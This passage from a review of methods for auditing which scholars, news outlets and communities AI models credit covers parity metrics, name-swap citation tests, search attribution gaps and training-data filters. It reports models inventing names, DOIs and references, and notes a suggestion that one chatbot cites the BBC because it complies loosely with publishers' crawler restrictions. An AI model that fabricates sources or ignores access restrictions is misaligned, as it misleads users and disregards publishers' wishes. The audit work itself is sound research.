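With three women, the list matches the field, so parity is 1. Diversity is (0.15 × 1.90 + 0.85 × 0.16) ÷ 0.69 = 0.61. With ten women, diversity reaches its maximum, but each group's share of the list is 35 percentage points away from its share of the field, so parity falls to 0.65.

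The top row matters most for a test of erasure, because a list with no women gets a parity score of 0.85, the same as a list with six women and well above a list with ten. Leaving out a group entirely can never lower the score by more than the group's share of the field, so a model could omit a group that makes up 2% of a discipline and still score 0.98. An evaluator concerned about omission should therefore report each group's share of the list divided by its share of the field, which is zero when the list omits the group.

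When Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for 100 physicists and specified women only, gender parity fell to its lowest level. This result could easily be misread, but it follows from the formula. A model that lists only women, as instructed, gets the bottom row of the table, and a model that follows an instruction to list only men gets the top row.

The drop in factual accuracy is more worrying. This score is the share of names on a list that match a real author in the APS records. It fell most when the prompt asked for women only and stayed high when the prompt asked for men only. The models may be able to name fewer women in physics and start making up names before they reach 100. But they may also be naming real women who never published in an APS journal, who count as errors under this score. Only the first would be a fault in the model. Looking up a sample of the unmatched names would show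 which explanation is right.

Asking for a gender-balanced list increased gender diversity, again with some loss of accuracy. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. With it on, accuracy held steady or improved slightly, but the lists became less diverse by gender and ethnicity. Parity fell for the top-100 request and changed little in most other tasks. None of the adjustments they tried improved both accuracy and parity.

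### Who is asking, and for how many names

Most audit prompts do not specify who is asking. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up? III*, varied the person asking. The prompt told the model that it was a PhD student seeking an adviser or a director seeking people to hire, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. The prompts were in English, Spanish or German, covered six disciplines, and asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors. With 43 models and ten repeats, this came to 928,800 queries. The team compared the answers with records of 6.7 million scholars.

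The country in the prompt affected who appeared, while the prompt's language and the role made almost no difference. Country accounted for 31% of the variation in the lists' geographic diversity and 24% of the variation in their ethnic diversity, while the choice of model accounted for about 2% of each. Prompts set in Ecuador and South Africa produced lists with ethnic parity about 0.12 lower than prompts set in Germany. Prompts set in Japan produced the least varied lists by ethnicity and country, and the most prominent scholars. An evaluator who compares models using prompts set in a single country could therefore spend a lot of effort on differences between models, which matter less than country.

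The study also counted a location error whenever a recommended scholar worked outside the country in the prompt, and results were about 30 points worse for Ecuador than for Germany. This rule seems harsh, because the prompt only placed the user in Ecuador and did not ask for scholars who work there. Ecuador also has far fewer professors to recommend, and a student in Quito may well want an adviser abroad. Still, users in Ecuador may rarely see their own country's researchers, and a prompt that explicitly asked for them would test this properly.

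List length has a large effect on parity that is unrelated to fairness. Lists of ten scored about 0.20 higher on gender parity than single names. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that this follows from the formula, since one person can't reproduce the proportions of a field. Names drawn at random from a field that is 15% women would have an average parity of 0.75 for one name, 0.87 for five and 0.91 for ten. A model that scored 0.87 would therefore match random selection on lists of five but do much worse than random on lists of 100, where the random average is about 0.97. Evaluators should compare each score with the average for random lists of the same length.

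Longer lists also contained more mistakes. The share of scholars who worked in the requested discipline was about 42 percentage points lower for lists of ten than for single names. Requests for junior professors produced errors much more often than requests for senior ones, and Barolo and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the models they tested. In a field that growing numbers of women have been joining, a model that mostly names senior scholars will also name fewer women, even if gender plays no part in the selection. An audit that reports only gender would not show this effect of seniority.

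### Invented people and papers

Before calculating any shares, an evaluator has to remove people and papers that don't exist. Barolo and colleagues asked six models to name experts in a subfield and give a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, for each one. Google's Gemma 2 gave the same DOI for every expert in physics education, and although the code had the right format, it belonged to no real publication. None of the models combined a real author, a real DOI and the requested subfield. Two models also named physicists when asked for the scientific "twin" of Kamala Harris.

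*Remembering Unequally* (2025) tests whether models can reconstruct a scholar's list of co-authors, and looks for biases between regions and disciplines. The task suits a study of credit because a famous name on a paper often draws attention away from the others. One response included advice to check an academic database, then five names as an example of what a search might find, with a request to verify them. It makes sense to record such answers separately from confident inventions, but not to count them as correct or ignore them, since a user can easily copy the names without the warning.

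Leaving invented names in would distort a count of how often a model names people from each group, because models reuse the same few names. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes how these names spread to the web and into academic publishing. It cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a fictional software developer 100 times and chose "Marcus Chen" every time. Models also often use "Dr. Sarah Chen". If a model attributed a made-up paper to her, software that guesses identity from names would record that an Asian woman had received credit.

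Removing unmatched references creates a different problem, which is clearest in a study of citations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from the 2025 conferences on language technology and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. Six models received the sentences on either side, along with the paper's title and section heading, and had to write a replacement that cited the same number of real works. The study directly compares the works the model cited with those the author cited in the same place, for almost 133,000 citations.

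The team found 86.7% of the authors' own references in Dimensions, a bibliographic database. For the models, the figure ranged from 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-5.1 at 70.5%. The team then checked 100 unmatched titles each from GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of these, 79% of GPT-5.1's and 97% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were either invented or real works with the wrong title. This suggests that roughly 23% of GPT-5.1's references overall and 59% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's had one of these faults.

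The analysis then excluded every reference that could not be matched to a real paper, as most such studies do. A famous paper's title probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data and an obscure one only a few times, so the model is more likely to get the obscure title wrong. If so, the matched references skew more towards famous papers than the model's full output does, and little-known authors lose credit through errors that the final score leaves out. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting the match rate next to every result and by tracing a sample of the faulty titles to the real papers behind them.

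The choice of database matters for the same reason. A model may be right about a person whom the database doesn't cover. In an extreme case from outside scholarship, *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports that matching answers against a fixed list of people captured only 0.5% of the individuals that models named. Publication databases are far more complete, but their gaps probably affect some groups more than others.

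### Changing only the authors' names

Audits provide some weak evidence that names influence the models' answers. When Barolo and colleagues asked Llama models for physicists whose careers resembled that of a man with a Spanish name, the models returned people with Latino names. But a Spanish-speaking physicist's real peers may include many other Spanish speakers, which could also explain the result. A controlled test rules out this explanation by changing only the name and keeping the research the same.

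*Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026; first posted in August 2025) is the clearest test of this kind on citations. He took 660 articles, 30 from each of 22 fields, and up to 50 of the works each one cited. He replaced the author names on every cited work with invented, clearly gendered English names, making one all-male version and one all-female version. He then gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku an article's title and abstract with a pool of 20, 30 or 48 of its references, and usually asked them to pick the ten most relevant.

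Some papers are more relevant than others, so the experiment rotated the author names among the papers. For example, when five papers in a pool of 20 carried names of the minority gender, each model received four versions of the pool. Every paper appeared once under the minority gender's names and three times under the majority's, always in the same position. Any difference in how often the model picked a paper therefore came from the names.

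The main measure is the *selection-rate ratio*:

selection-rate ratio = a group's share of the selected papers ÷ its share of the pool

Suppose that 16 of 48 papers carry women's names, and the model picks ten papers, including three of those 16. The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.33 = 0.9, and the ratio for men is 0.70 ÷ 0.67 = 1.05. A ratio of 1 means the model picked a group in proportion to its share of the pool.

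GPT-4o was more likely to pick a paper with men's names whenever the pool was unbalanced, even when most of the papers carried women's names. The fairest test compares each gender's names in pools where that gender is the minority. In that comparison, GPT-4o picked papers about 9% more often when they carried men's names, equivalent to a chance of 21.8% instead of 20%. This would make little difference to a single reading list, but a literature tool may produce thousands of them. The gap was smallest in the social sciences and humanities.

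The two Claude models instead favoured papers with names of whichever gender had more papers in the pool, mainly in the larger pools. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant gender gap in most conditions. In fields where men write most of the papers, the Claude pattern would still lead to fewer citations for women, even though these models had no consistent preference for men.

No model showed a significant gap in pools that were half and half. If GPT-4o simply gave men's names a small bonus, a gap should have appeared in these pools too. Its preference seems to depend on the mix of names in the list, and the experiment does not explain why. Evaluators who tested only balanced pools would have found no significant gap in any model, but real reading lists are rarely balanced.

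Telling GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet not to prefer male authors or the majority gender, and not to guess gender from names, helped only modestly, and the preference for the majority grew when women were the majority. Removing the names before the model reads the list is a much better solution when the task is to judge relevance. One objection is that author information is often important in choosing references. That is true of some searches, but a tool can put the names back after it has made its selection.

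The experiment is a limited guide to real use. Every paper in a pool was one the article had actually cited, so the papers probably differed little in relevance, which left more room for names to influence the results. Most research teams also include both men and women. Some of the papers were old enough that the models may have seen them in training with their real authors. The models are now well out of date. Repeating the experiment on current models would be inexpensive and more useful than debating whether the old results still hold.

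This method can also test more than gender. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a candidate's credentials the same and separately varies the name (John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan) and the institution, which ranges from MIT to the Universidad de Guayaquil in Ecuador. The models, which include the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, score candidates instead of choosing citations, but an evaluator could use the same design to test whether a model passes over a scholar from Guayaquil because of their name or their institution when it chooses whom to cite.

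### Why the studies disagree

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion than most studies. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and GLM, a Chinese model, for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, and separately for 50 important papers. They found no significant difference in gender, race or country between the recommended scholars and those on a list of genuinely important ones. If anything, the models named slightly more people from developing countries.

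Studies also disagree about whether models favour recent papers. Algaba and colleagues, whose work He summarises, found that models writing reference lists prefer recent and highly cited papers. Tian and colleagues also found a preference for recent work, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that models choose older papers than human authors do.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
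| Barolo and colleagues | Recommend physicists | All APS authors | Too many White and US-based scholars |
| Tian and colleagues | Recommend AI scholars and papers | Hand-picked lists of the most important ones | No significant gap by gender, race or country; papers more recent |
| Jiangen He | Choose from a supplied list | The same papers under other names | GPT-4o favoured men, the Claude models the majority |
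| Algaba and colleagues | Write reference lists | Human citations | Papers more recent and more cited |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Replace a removed citation | The authors' own choice | Papers older and more cited |

The third column probably explains more than any other. Barolo and colleagues compared the models' lists with everyone who had published in APS journals, while Tian and colleagues compared theirs with an elite they had selected by citation counts and their own judgement. If that elite is mostly male and from rich countries, a model that names the same sort of people will show no gap. Tian and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of how well the models represented AI researchers in general.

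The test was also too small to reliably detect even a large difference. If women were 20% of the experts' list and only 10% of the model's, a standard test with 50 names on each side would detect the difference less than 30% of the time. Tian and colleagues describe their hypotheses of bias as "rejected", but a non-significant result from a test this small is closer to inconclusive. Their checking procedure also counted any paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, so a model that recommended a good but little-cited paper would have been marked wrong.

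The choice of comparison also explains an apparent contradiction in the same study. Its abstract says that models tend to recommend highly cited literature, but its results table lists that hypothesis as rejected. The models did tend to recommend well-cited papers over obscure ones, but the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the hand-picked list, which consists of some of the most cited papers in AI.

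The disagreement over age has a similar explanation, at least in part. Suppose a model's typical recommendation dates from 2019. Its recommendations would seem skewed toward new work when compared with a list of the most important machine learning papers with a typical date of 2015, but toward old work when compared with the references in a 2025 conference paper with a typical date of 2022. These dates are invented, but Tian and colleagues and Liu, Chen and colleagues made similar comparisons.

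Training dates also contribute. The conference papers in *Citing Less Critically* all came out after the models' training data ended, so their authors could cite work the models had never seen. This can't be the full explanation, because the gap remained when the team looked only at older papers the models could have known. The gap also depended on why a work was cited. When a sentence disagreed with the cited work or presented it as a rival, the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the authors chose. Authors tend to cite the newest research in such sentences. The difference from Algaba and colleagues' findings is harder to explain, since both studies used human citations as the standard. Differences in the models, the fields and the amount of surrounding text could all contribute.

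The studies agree much more that models favour highly cited papers and scholars. When a sentence supported the cited work, the models in *Citing Less Critically* chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices. Algaba and colleagues found the same preference, and so did the audits of physicists. This preference, an automated form of the Matthew effect, has the strongest support of all the findings here. A model could therefore pass He's test and still name too few marginalised scholars, because many of them have fewer citations.

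### Whether matching the record is fair

There is a reasonable case for making a parity score of 1 the target. A developer can't change who became a physicist, and someone who asks for the most influential people in a field wants a true answer, even if the influence is unfairly distributed. A model that presented condensed matter physics as half female would hide an inequality, since women are 14% of its APS authors.

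But the records are partly a product of the harm that the evaluator is trying to measure. Citation counts can already contain the Matilda effect, and a model that reproduces them passes it on. Suppose that women write 20% of the papers in a field and receive 16% of the citations. A tool that gives them 16% of the places on every new reading list has perfect parity with the citations, but it helps to maintain the gap because people go on to cite the papers on reading lists. Measured against authorship, the tool's parity is 0.96, which looks close to equal even though women are getting a fifth less than their share.

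Human citation habits are not a neutral standard either. In *Citing Less Critically*, 7% to 10% of human authors' citations went to themselves or their direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. A model that matched human behaviour would copy this habit too. Citing an author's circle less could help researchers outside it, but the models mostly cited famous papers instead. The measurement covers only about a quarter of the human authors' citations, because many researchers, particularly those outside Western institutions, could not be placed in the network of collaborators.

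The right comparison depends on what the user asked for. Citations are a sensible reference for a question about influence. They are a poor one when a student needs an adviser or a conference needs a speaker, because hundreds of people would be suitable and they don't need to be famous. The reference for those requests should be researchers who are currently active and qualified. The full APS records are not ideal here, because they include people who published when physics had very few women. If women were 15% of all authors since 1893 but 25% of those working today, a model that named 15% women as possible advisers would score as having reached parity while leaving out two in every five of the women it should have named.

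If there is independent evidence that the record under-credits a group, a model that matches the record should not be counted as crediting that group fairly. Controlled tests that change only the author's name avoid part of this problem. They need no reference distribution, because the same paper deserves the same chance of being named whoever wrote it. However, they do not measure gaps that the model inherits through citation counts.

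Another way to avoid relying on counts of past recognition is to use discoveries for which historians have established who did the work, including cases where somebody else got the recognition at the time. An evaluator could ask a model who made each discovery and compare its answers with the historians' findings. The sample would be small, and it would probably overstate models' accuracy, because the cases historians have corrected are also the ones people have since written about most.

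## Measuring which sources get credit when a model searches the web

If a model lists scholars from its parameters, an evaluator cannot tell from the list at what stage the missing names were lost. When a chatbot searches the web, the evaluator can sometimes find out by comparing the pages it retrieved with the links it shows. Most of this research covers news, because outlets are easy to identify and a question about last week's events forces the system to search.

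### Four points where a source can lose credit

A source can lose credit because the search doesn't retrieve it, the model retrieves it but doesn't use it, the answer uses it without citing it, or the answer cites it wrongly. A wrong citation might be an invented link, a link to a page that doesn't support the claim, or credit to a site that republished somebody else's reporting.

Suppose a system retrieves ten pages about a flood, four of them from local outlets, and cites five, one of them local. The steps after retrieval halved the local share, from 40% of the pages retrieved to 20% of those cited. If 60% of the relevant pages on the web were local, retrieval had already cut that share by a third. A better search engine would fix only the loss at retrieval.

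One such answer is weak evidence, because picking five of the ten pages at random would select at most one local page 26% of the time. The same average over 20 unrelated questions would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The calculation also requires a complete list of the retrieved pages. If the system logged only the five pages that the answer cited, local outlets would make up 20% of both the retrieved and the cited pages, and the whole loss would seem to have happened during the search.

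Real logs seem to have this problem. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that systems visited with the pages they cited in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten pages and cited five. GPT-4o's log typically showed two pages visited and two cited, but this apparently perfect attribution may reflect an incomplete log. 7% of GPT-4o's citations were to pages missing from the log, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI discloses little beyond the pages an answer cites.

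Their measure, the *attribution gap*, is the number of pages visited minus the number cited. It treats every page in the log as used, so it counts pages that the model read but didn't use along with pages that it used without credit. An evaluator can partly separate the two by looking for a figure or quotation that appears on only one of the retrieved pages. If the answer repeats it, the model almost certainly used that page.

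A controlled test would be more reliable. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of pages, removes one, and checks whether the answer changes. Swapping the outlets' names between pages, as Jiangen He did with authors' names, would show whether the name itself affects who gets cited.

| Where credit is lost | What an outsider can check | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrieved | The search log, if there is one, and ordinary search results for the same question | Logs may omit pages |
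| Retrieved but not used | Whether details unique to the page are missing from the answer | The page may have influenced the answer in other ways |
| Used but not cited | Whether those details appear without a link or a name | A page outside the log may contain the same details |
| Cited wrongly | Whether the link works, supports the claim and leads to the original | A working link can lead to a copy |

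### When a site is missing from the search

Sometimes a chatbot doesn't cite a source because the publisher has asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, as the BBC has. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Grok 4 cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. The researchers think Grok's higher figure may reflect looser compliance with publishers' requests rather than better search.

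Some Indigenous organisations block crawlers to keep control of their material. A low citation count for their sites would mean that a company had respected their wishes, and an evaluator who treated it as erasure would be pushing the company to disregard those wishes. Checking each site's access rules before the test avoids this mistake.

Licensing has a similar effect. *Revealed*, from the British think tank IPPR, found that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news questions. Yet the BBC appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. A small outlet's absence from a single chatbot is therefore weak evidence about AI search in general.

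Other sites are missing because the search works badly in their language. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant seafarers at 7%, but models asked about it found English pages that said 10% to 12% and answered from those. Across all languages, 71.5% of errors came from finding no useful page or finding one with different details.

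English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, but its share of citations was only 3.1%. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and languages with far fewer speakers and websites may well do worse, though this study can't show by how much.

### Comparing chatbots with ordinary search

A low share of local sources may not be due to the model, because an ordinary search might have returned just as few. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, tested this by sending the same questions to search engines and language models. They chose 1,901 events in nine countries, all from April and May 2025, from a database of worldwide news coverage, and used an AI model to turn each headline into a question. They sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four language models with web search available (GPT-4o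 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar), making 49,207 requests in total.

The researchers set the user's location to either the country of the event or the United States, and asked in either English or the country's main language (Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti and Spanish elsewhere). Combining these gave four kinds of user. The table shows how many percentage points each model's share of domestic news outlets was above or below the search engines' average.

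| User | Location | Language | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Event's country | Local | −3.6 | −9.2 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | United States | Local | +1.5 (n.s.) | −4.1 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | Event's country | English | +5.9 | +1.0 (n.s.) | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | United States | English | +3.4 | −0.4 (n.s.) | −2.3 | +1.8 |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

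For local users, 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic. Every model's share was lower, by 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points, which is roughly 9% to 28% below that of an ordinary search. Many audits ask questions only in English from the United States. Such an audit would have found GPT-4o mini and Sonar better than search engines on this measure, and would have missed the shortfall for local users, who have the most at stake.

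The comparison with search engines also helps because nobody can say what share of the sources should have been Venezuelan. Some of the events were largely American, such as the Trump administration's attempt to remove legal protections from Venezuelan migrants, and US outlets are sensible sources for those. The search engines answered the same questions, so these events affect both sides of the comparison.

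Search engines are still a poor standard of fairness, because they favour richer countries with more websites and differ from one another. In Peru, Google's share of domestic news differed from the other two engines' by more than 20 percentage points. Google returned the least domestic news of the three for every kind of user. GPT-4o mini's shortfall in domestic news for local users was not significant when compared with Google alone.

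The models are also hard to compare with each other. Kerche and colleagues counted every page retrieved by three of them, but for GPT-4o mini they could see only the pages it cited. In the flood example, this is like recording 40% for one system and 20% for another. GPT-4o mini's figure includes any loss of local sources between retrieval and citation. The other three might also lose local sources at that stage, but the study would not detect it. The ranking of the models is therefore weak evidence, but the shortfall for local users is fairly convincing because all four models show it.

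All four models are old, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Outside researchers may soon get better data, because the European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. The designation gives approved researchers the right to request data on risks such as a loss of media diversity.

### When a few outlets get most of the citations

Small outlets can also lose credit when models repeatedly cite the same large ones. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 models. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The 20 most cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% of those from Google's and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

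Yang also calculated the *Gini index*, which runs from 0, when every outlet gets the same number of citations, towards 1, when a single outlet gets them all. Citations from OpenAI's models were again the most concentrated, at 0.83. Perplexity's were more concentrated than Google's, at 0.77 and 0.69, the reverse of their order on the top-20 measure. Google cited 881 news outlets, while Perplexity cited 1,430, many of them only once or twice, which raises its index.

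This makes the Gini index a risky choice for a test of erasure. The index ignores outlets that the model never cites, so a model can score better by omitting them completely. Suppose a model cites ten national papers ten times each, so the index is 0. An update then adds one citation each for ten community papers. The index rises to 0.41, which suggests that the model has become less fair, even though ten more outlets now get some credit.

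Kerche and colleagues used a measure that handles this better. They calculated the chance that two sources, taken from answers to different questions, come from the same outlet, and then inverted it, so a chance of one in 20 gives 20 "effective" outlets. In the example, the update would raise the figure from 10 to about 12.

On this measure, local users asking about events in their own country got 24 effective outlets from Google, 54 from Bing, 42 from Grok 3 and 16 from GPT-4o mini. The paper's general conclusion that models return less diverse news is therefore too broad, at least for these users. Diversity also can't replace a count of local sources. Grok drew on more effective outlets than Google, but it gave local users 9.5 points less domestic news than the average search engine.

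*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations with web traffic in 76 countries to test whether large outlets get more citations because more people read them. On a standard index of market concentration, citations from five AI systems were typically 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, so audience size can't fully explain the pattern. Some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few links.

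Market pressure is unlikely to correct any of this. Yang analysed 1,534 pairs of answers that users had compared and found that users preferred longer answers, but that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news outlets had a significant effect on their choice.

### Whether the citations are correct

The largest international test of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini did worst, largely because of its sourcing.

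Broadcasters have a stake in the result because these products compete with them for audiences. More importantly, a 31% error rate doesn't show that community outlets are under-credited. That would require evidence that answers misattribute their reporting more often than national outlets' reporting.

A model can also link to a source correctly without naming it in the text. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, questioned four models on 140 recent articles from Canadian outlets, with web search turned on. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. Naming rates ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. They rose to between 74% and 97% when the prompt asked for sources, so the models could name sources but usually didn't unless asked. These figures may overstate credit, because a link to any Canadian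 news site counted, whether or not that site had done the reporting.

How an evaluator defines a citation can greatly change the result. Strauss and colleagues counted links in the text of an answer and found none in 92% of Gemini's answers. Yang used data from the same platform and found that Google's models cited 881 news outlets. Yang probably counted something different, such as links attached to the answer. Evaluators should report links in the text and attached links separately, along with whether the text names the source.

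### Indigenous sources

The studies by Kerche and colleagues, Yang and Carragher don't classify outlets by the community they serve. Few studies do, and the most relevant one is small. For *Indigenous Representation in Commercial Search*, Cohen (2025) collected 1,260 questions and answers about Aboriginal people from Google. Of the answers, 150 were AI Overviews and the rest were featured snippets, which quote a single page. Both types of answer cited websites run by Indigenous organisations relatively infrequently. Cohen gives no percentage, so the finding can't serve as a baseline for later tests.

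The close reading is more informative than the count. In response to a recurring question about skin tone, Google showed a snippet from an article by a eugenicist. The same text later appeared in AI Overviews, mixed with fragments of essays by Aboriginal leaders and writers. Counting links would show that Aboriginal authors had received credit, even though a reader couldn't tell their words from the eugenicist's. Other overviews described the distant past in somebody else's terms, then presented Indigenous knowledge as an additional perspective, which is closer to simplification than omission.

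A larger test could begin with stories that Indigenous or ethnic-community outlets reported first. The evaluator would ask the model about each story and follow it through the four points of loss. They would do the same for stories that mainstream outlets of similar size broke on similar subjects, because small outlets of every kind probably lose credit when larger ones rewrite their work. If community outlets lose more credit than these mainstream outlets, that is much better evidence of under-crediting than a low share of links.

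### What a citation is worth

Carragher cites an estimate that users click on about one in twenty AI citations, a far lower rate than in ordinary search. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through at all.

Suppose 1,000 people read an answer that links to a community newspaper without naming it. If one in twenty clicks the link, about 50 people visit the paper, and many of the other 950 never learn that it exists. If the answer names the paper in its text, everyone who reads that sentence learns who did the reporting, although the paper still gets little traffic or advertising money. Naming a source therefore does more for its recognition than linking to it does, but less for its income. A link is still useful when few people click it, because anyone can use it to check the claim and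 the outlet can see that its work was used.

An increase in citations is good evidence that a system has become more transparent, but only weak evidence that marginalised outlets have gained readers. Showing a gain in readers would require traffic data from the outlets.

### Whether domestic outlets can stand in for marginalised voices

Counting domestic outlets is easy, and it captures a real inequality between countries. If people in Haiti mostly read foreign accounts of Haitian events, Haitian journalists have lost some control over how the world describes their country. But the count is weaker evidence about marginalised groups within a country, because a country label doesn't distinguish between those groups.

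One event in the Latin American study was a United Nations warning that Indigenous groups in Colombia face extinction. A national newspaper in Bogotá would count as domestic whether or not it quoted anyone from those groups. An Indigenous organisation's website might not count at all, because the analysis kept only sites classified as news media. Journalists who had fled Venezuela and registered their site in the United States could count as foreign.

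Domestic outlets can also belong to the people in power. Carragher found that 16.7% of citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media when users asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. In those countries, a rise in domestic citations could easily mean more credit for the government and less for the minorities it silences.

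An automated count of local sources could give high scores to answers that cite partisan sites made to look like local newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, checked 168 chatbot answers about US elections in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of them cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

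A domestic share is fair evidence for a claim about countries, such as "this system gives Peruvian outlets less credit than Google does". To support a claim about marginalised people, an evaluator needs a list of outlets that the community runs or recognises, and should count state-controlled outlets separately.

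## Examining what the training data contains and what filters removed

A chatbot that answers without searching the web relies on what it learned in training. If the developer has published the training data, an evaluator can search it for a group's work. The evaluator would naturally start by counting the group's works, then compare the collection before and after each filter, and then check whether authors' names, licences and community labels survived. Finding a work in the data shows that a model could have learned from it, but not that the work influenced any particular answer.

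Most open text collections start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The most studied is C4, a collection of 365 million documents that Google researchers made from the archive's April 2019 edition.

### Counting a group's work

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used software trained on tweets to identify documents in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They examined 12 open collections and a further version of C4. The share of such documents ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. C4 had 280,604, or about one in every 1,300 documents.

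These shares are far below Black Americans' share of the US population, but population share is a weak basis for comparison here because not all Black Americans speak the variety, and those who do may write their web pages in another one.

The software's mistakes are a bigger problem. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of the C4 documents. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the documents to which the software gave a 50% to 60% probability of containing it, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many of the documents it wrongly gave a high probability were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

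Counting documents also doesn't separate a community's writing from imitations of it. The readers thought 51% of the C4 documents containing the features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below." More documents like this would raise the count but make simplification worse, so evaluators should read a sample before treating a higher count as an improvement.

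### Comparing the collection before and after each filter

Evaluators can compare the data before and after filtering without first agreeing on what share each group should have. If a filter removes 8% of all documents but 40% of one group's, they can ask why.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was the first well-known comparison of this kind. C4's developers had removed every document containing any word from a blocklist originally written to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without that step and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

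Of 100,000 removed documents grouped by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more strongly linked to removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. Manual review of a small sample of removed documents found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of this sample was therefore material the blocklist was meant to remove, but the blocklist also removed pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

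Deas and colleagues' counts give a similar result. The blocklist removed 37% of the 447,032 C4 documents labelled as African American Language, compared with about 8% of the whole collection. Both studies used the same labelling software, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

Wrong labels can greatly inflate the apparent loss. Suppose the software labels 1,000 documents as a community's writing, but only 400 are genuine and the other 600 are spam. If the filter removes half of the spam and a fifth of the genuine documents, it removes 380 in total. The measured loss is 38%, but the community has lost only 20% of its writing. Evaluators can check for this by reading a sample of the documents from before filtering and another from after.

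The same problem affects Deas and colleagues' test of 16 newer filters, 13 of which scored White Mainstream English higher than African American Language. The test used documents that the software had labelled with a probability of at least 80%, the range in which the human readers of C4 had confirmed fewer than a third of the labels. Some of the filters may have correctly given low scores to spam.

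For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extracted website creators' jobs and locations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million sites, rather than guessing who was behind each page. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Some were *quality filters*, which score how closely a page resembles writing that the developers consider good. For most filters, the team simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a group whose pages scored like everyone else's would lose about 10% of them.

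A filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed 31% of home inspectors' pages, while 43% of game developers' pages scored in the top 10%. A filter modelled on the sources that Wikipedia cites removed 25% of quilters' pages and 24% of crafters'. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs also tended to score lower, an effect that was small but statistically significant.

Filters that check whether a page is in English gave low scores to pages from Asia, even after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic. One filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained a second language, but the software also misclassified English text as another language when the text contained the names of local people, places and products. A page that credits local artists is likely to contain many such names.

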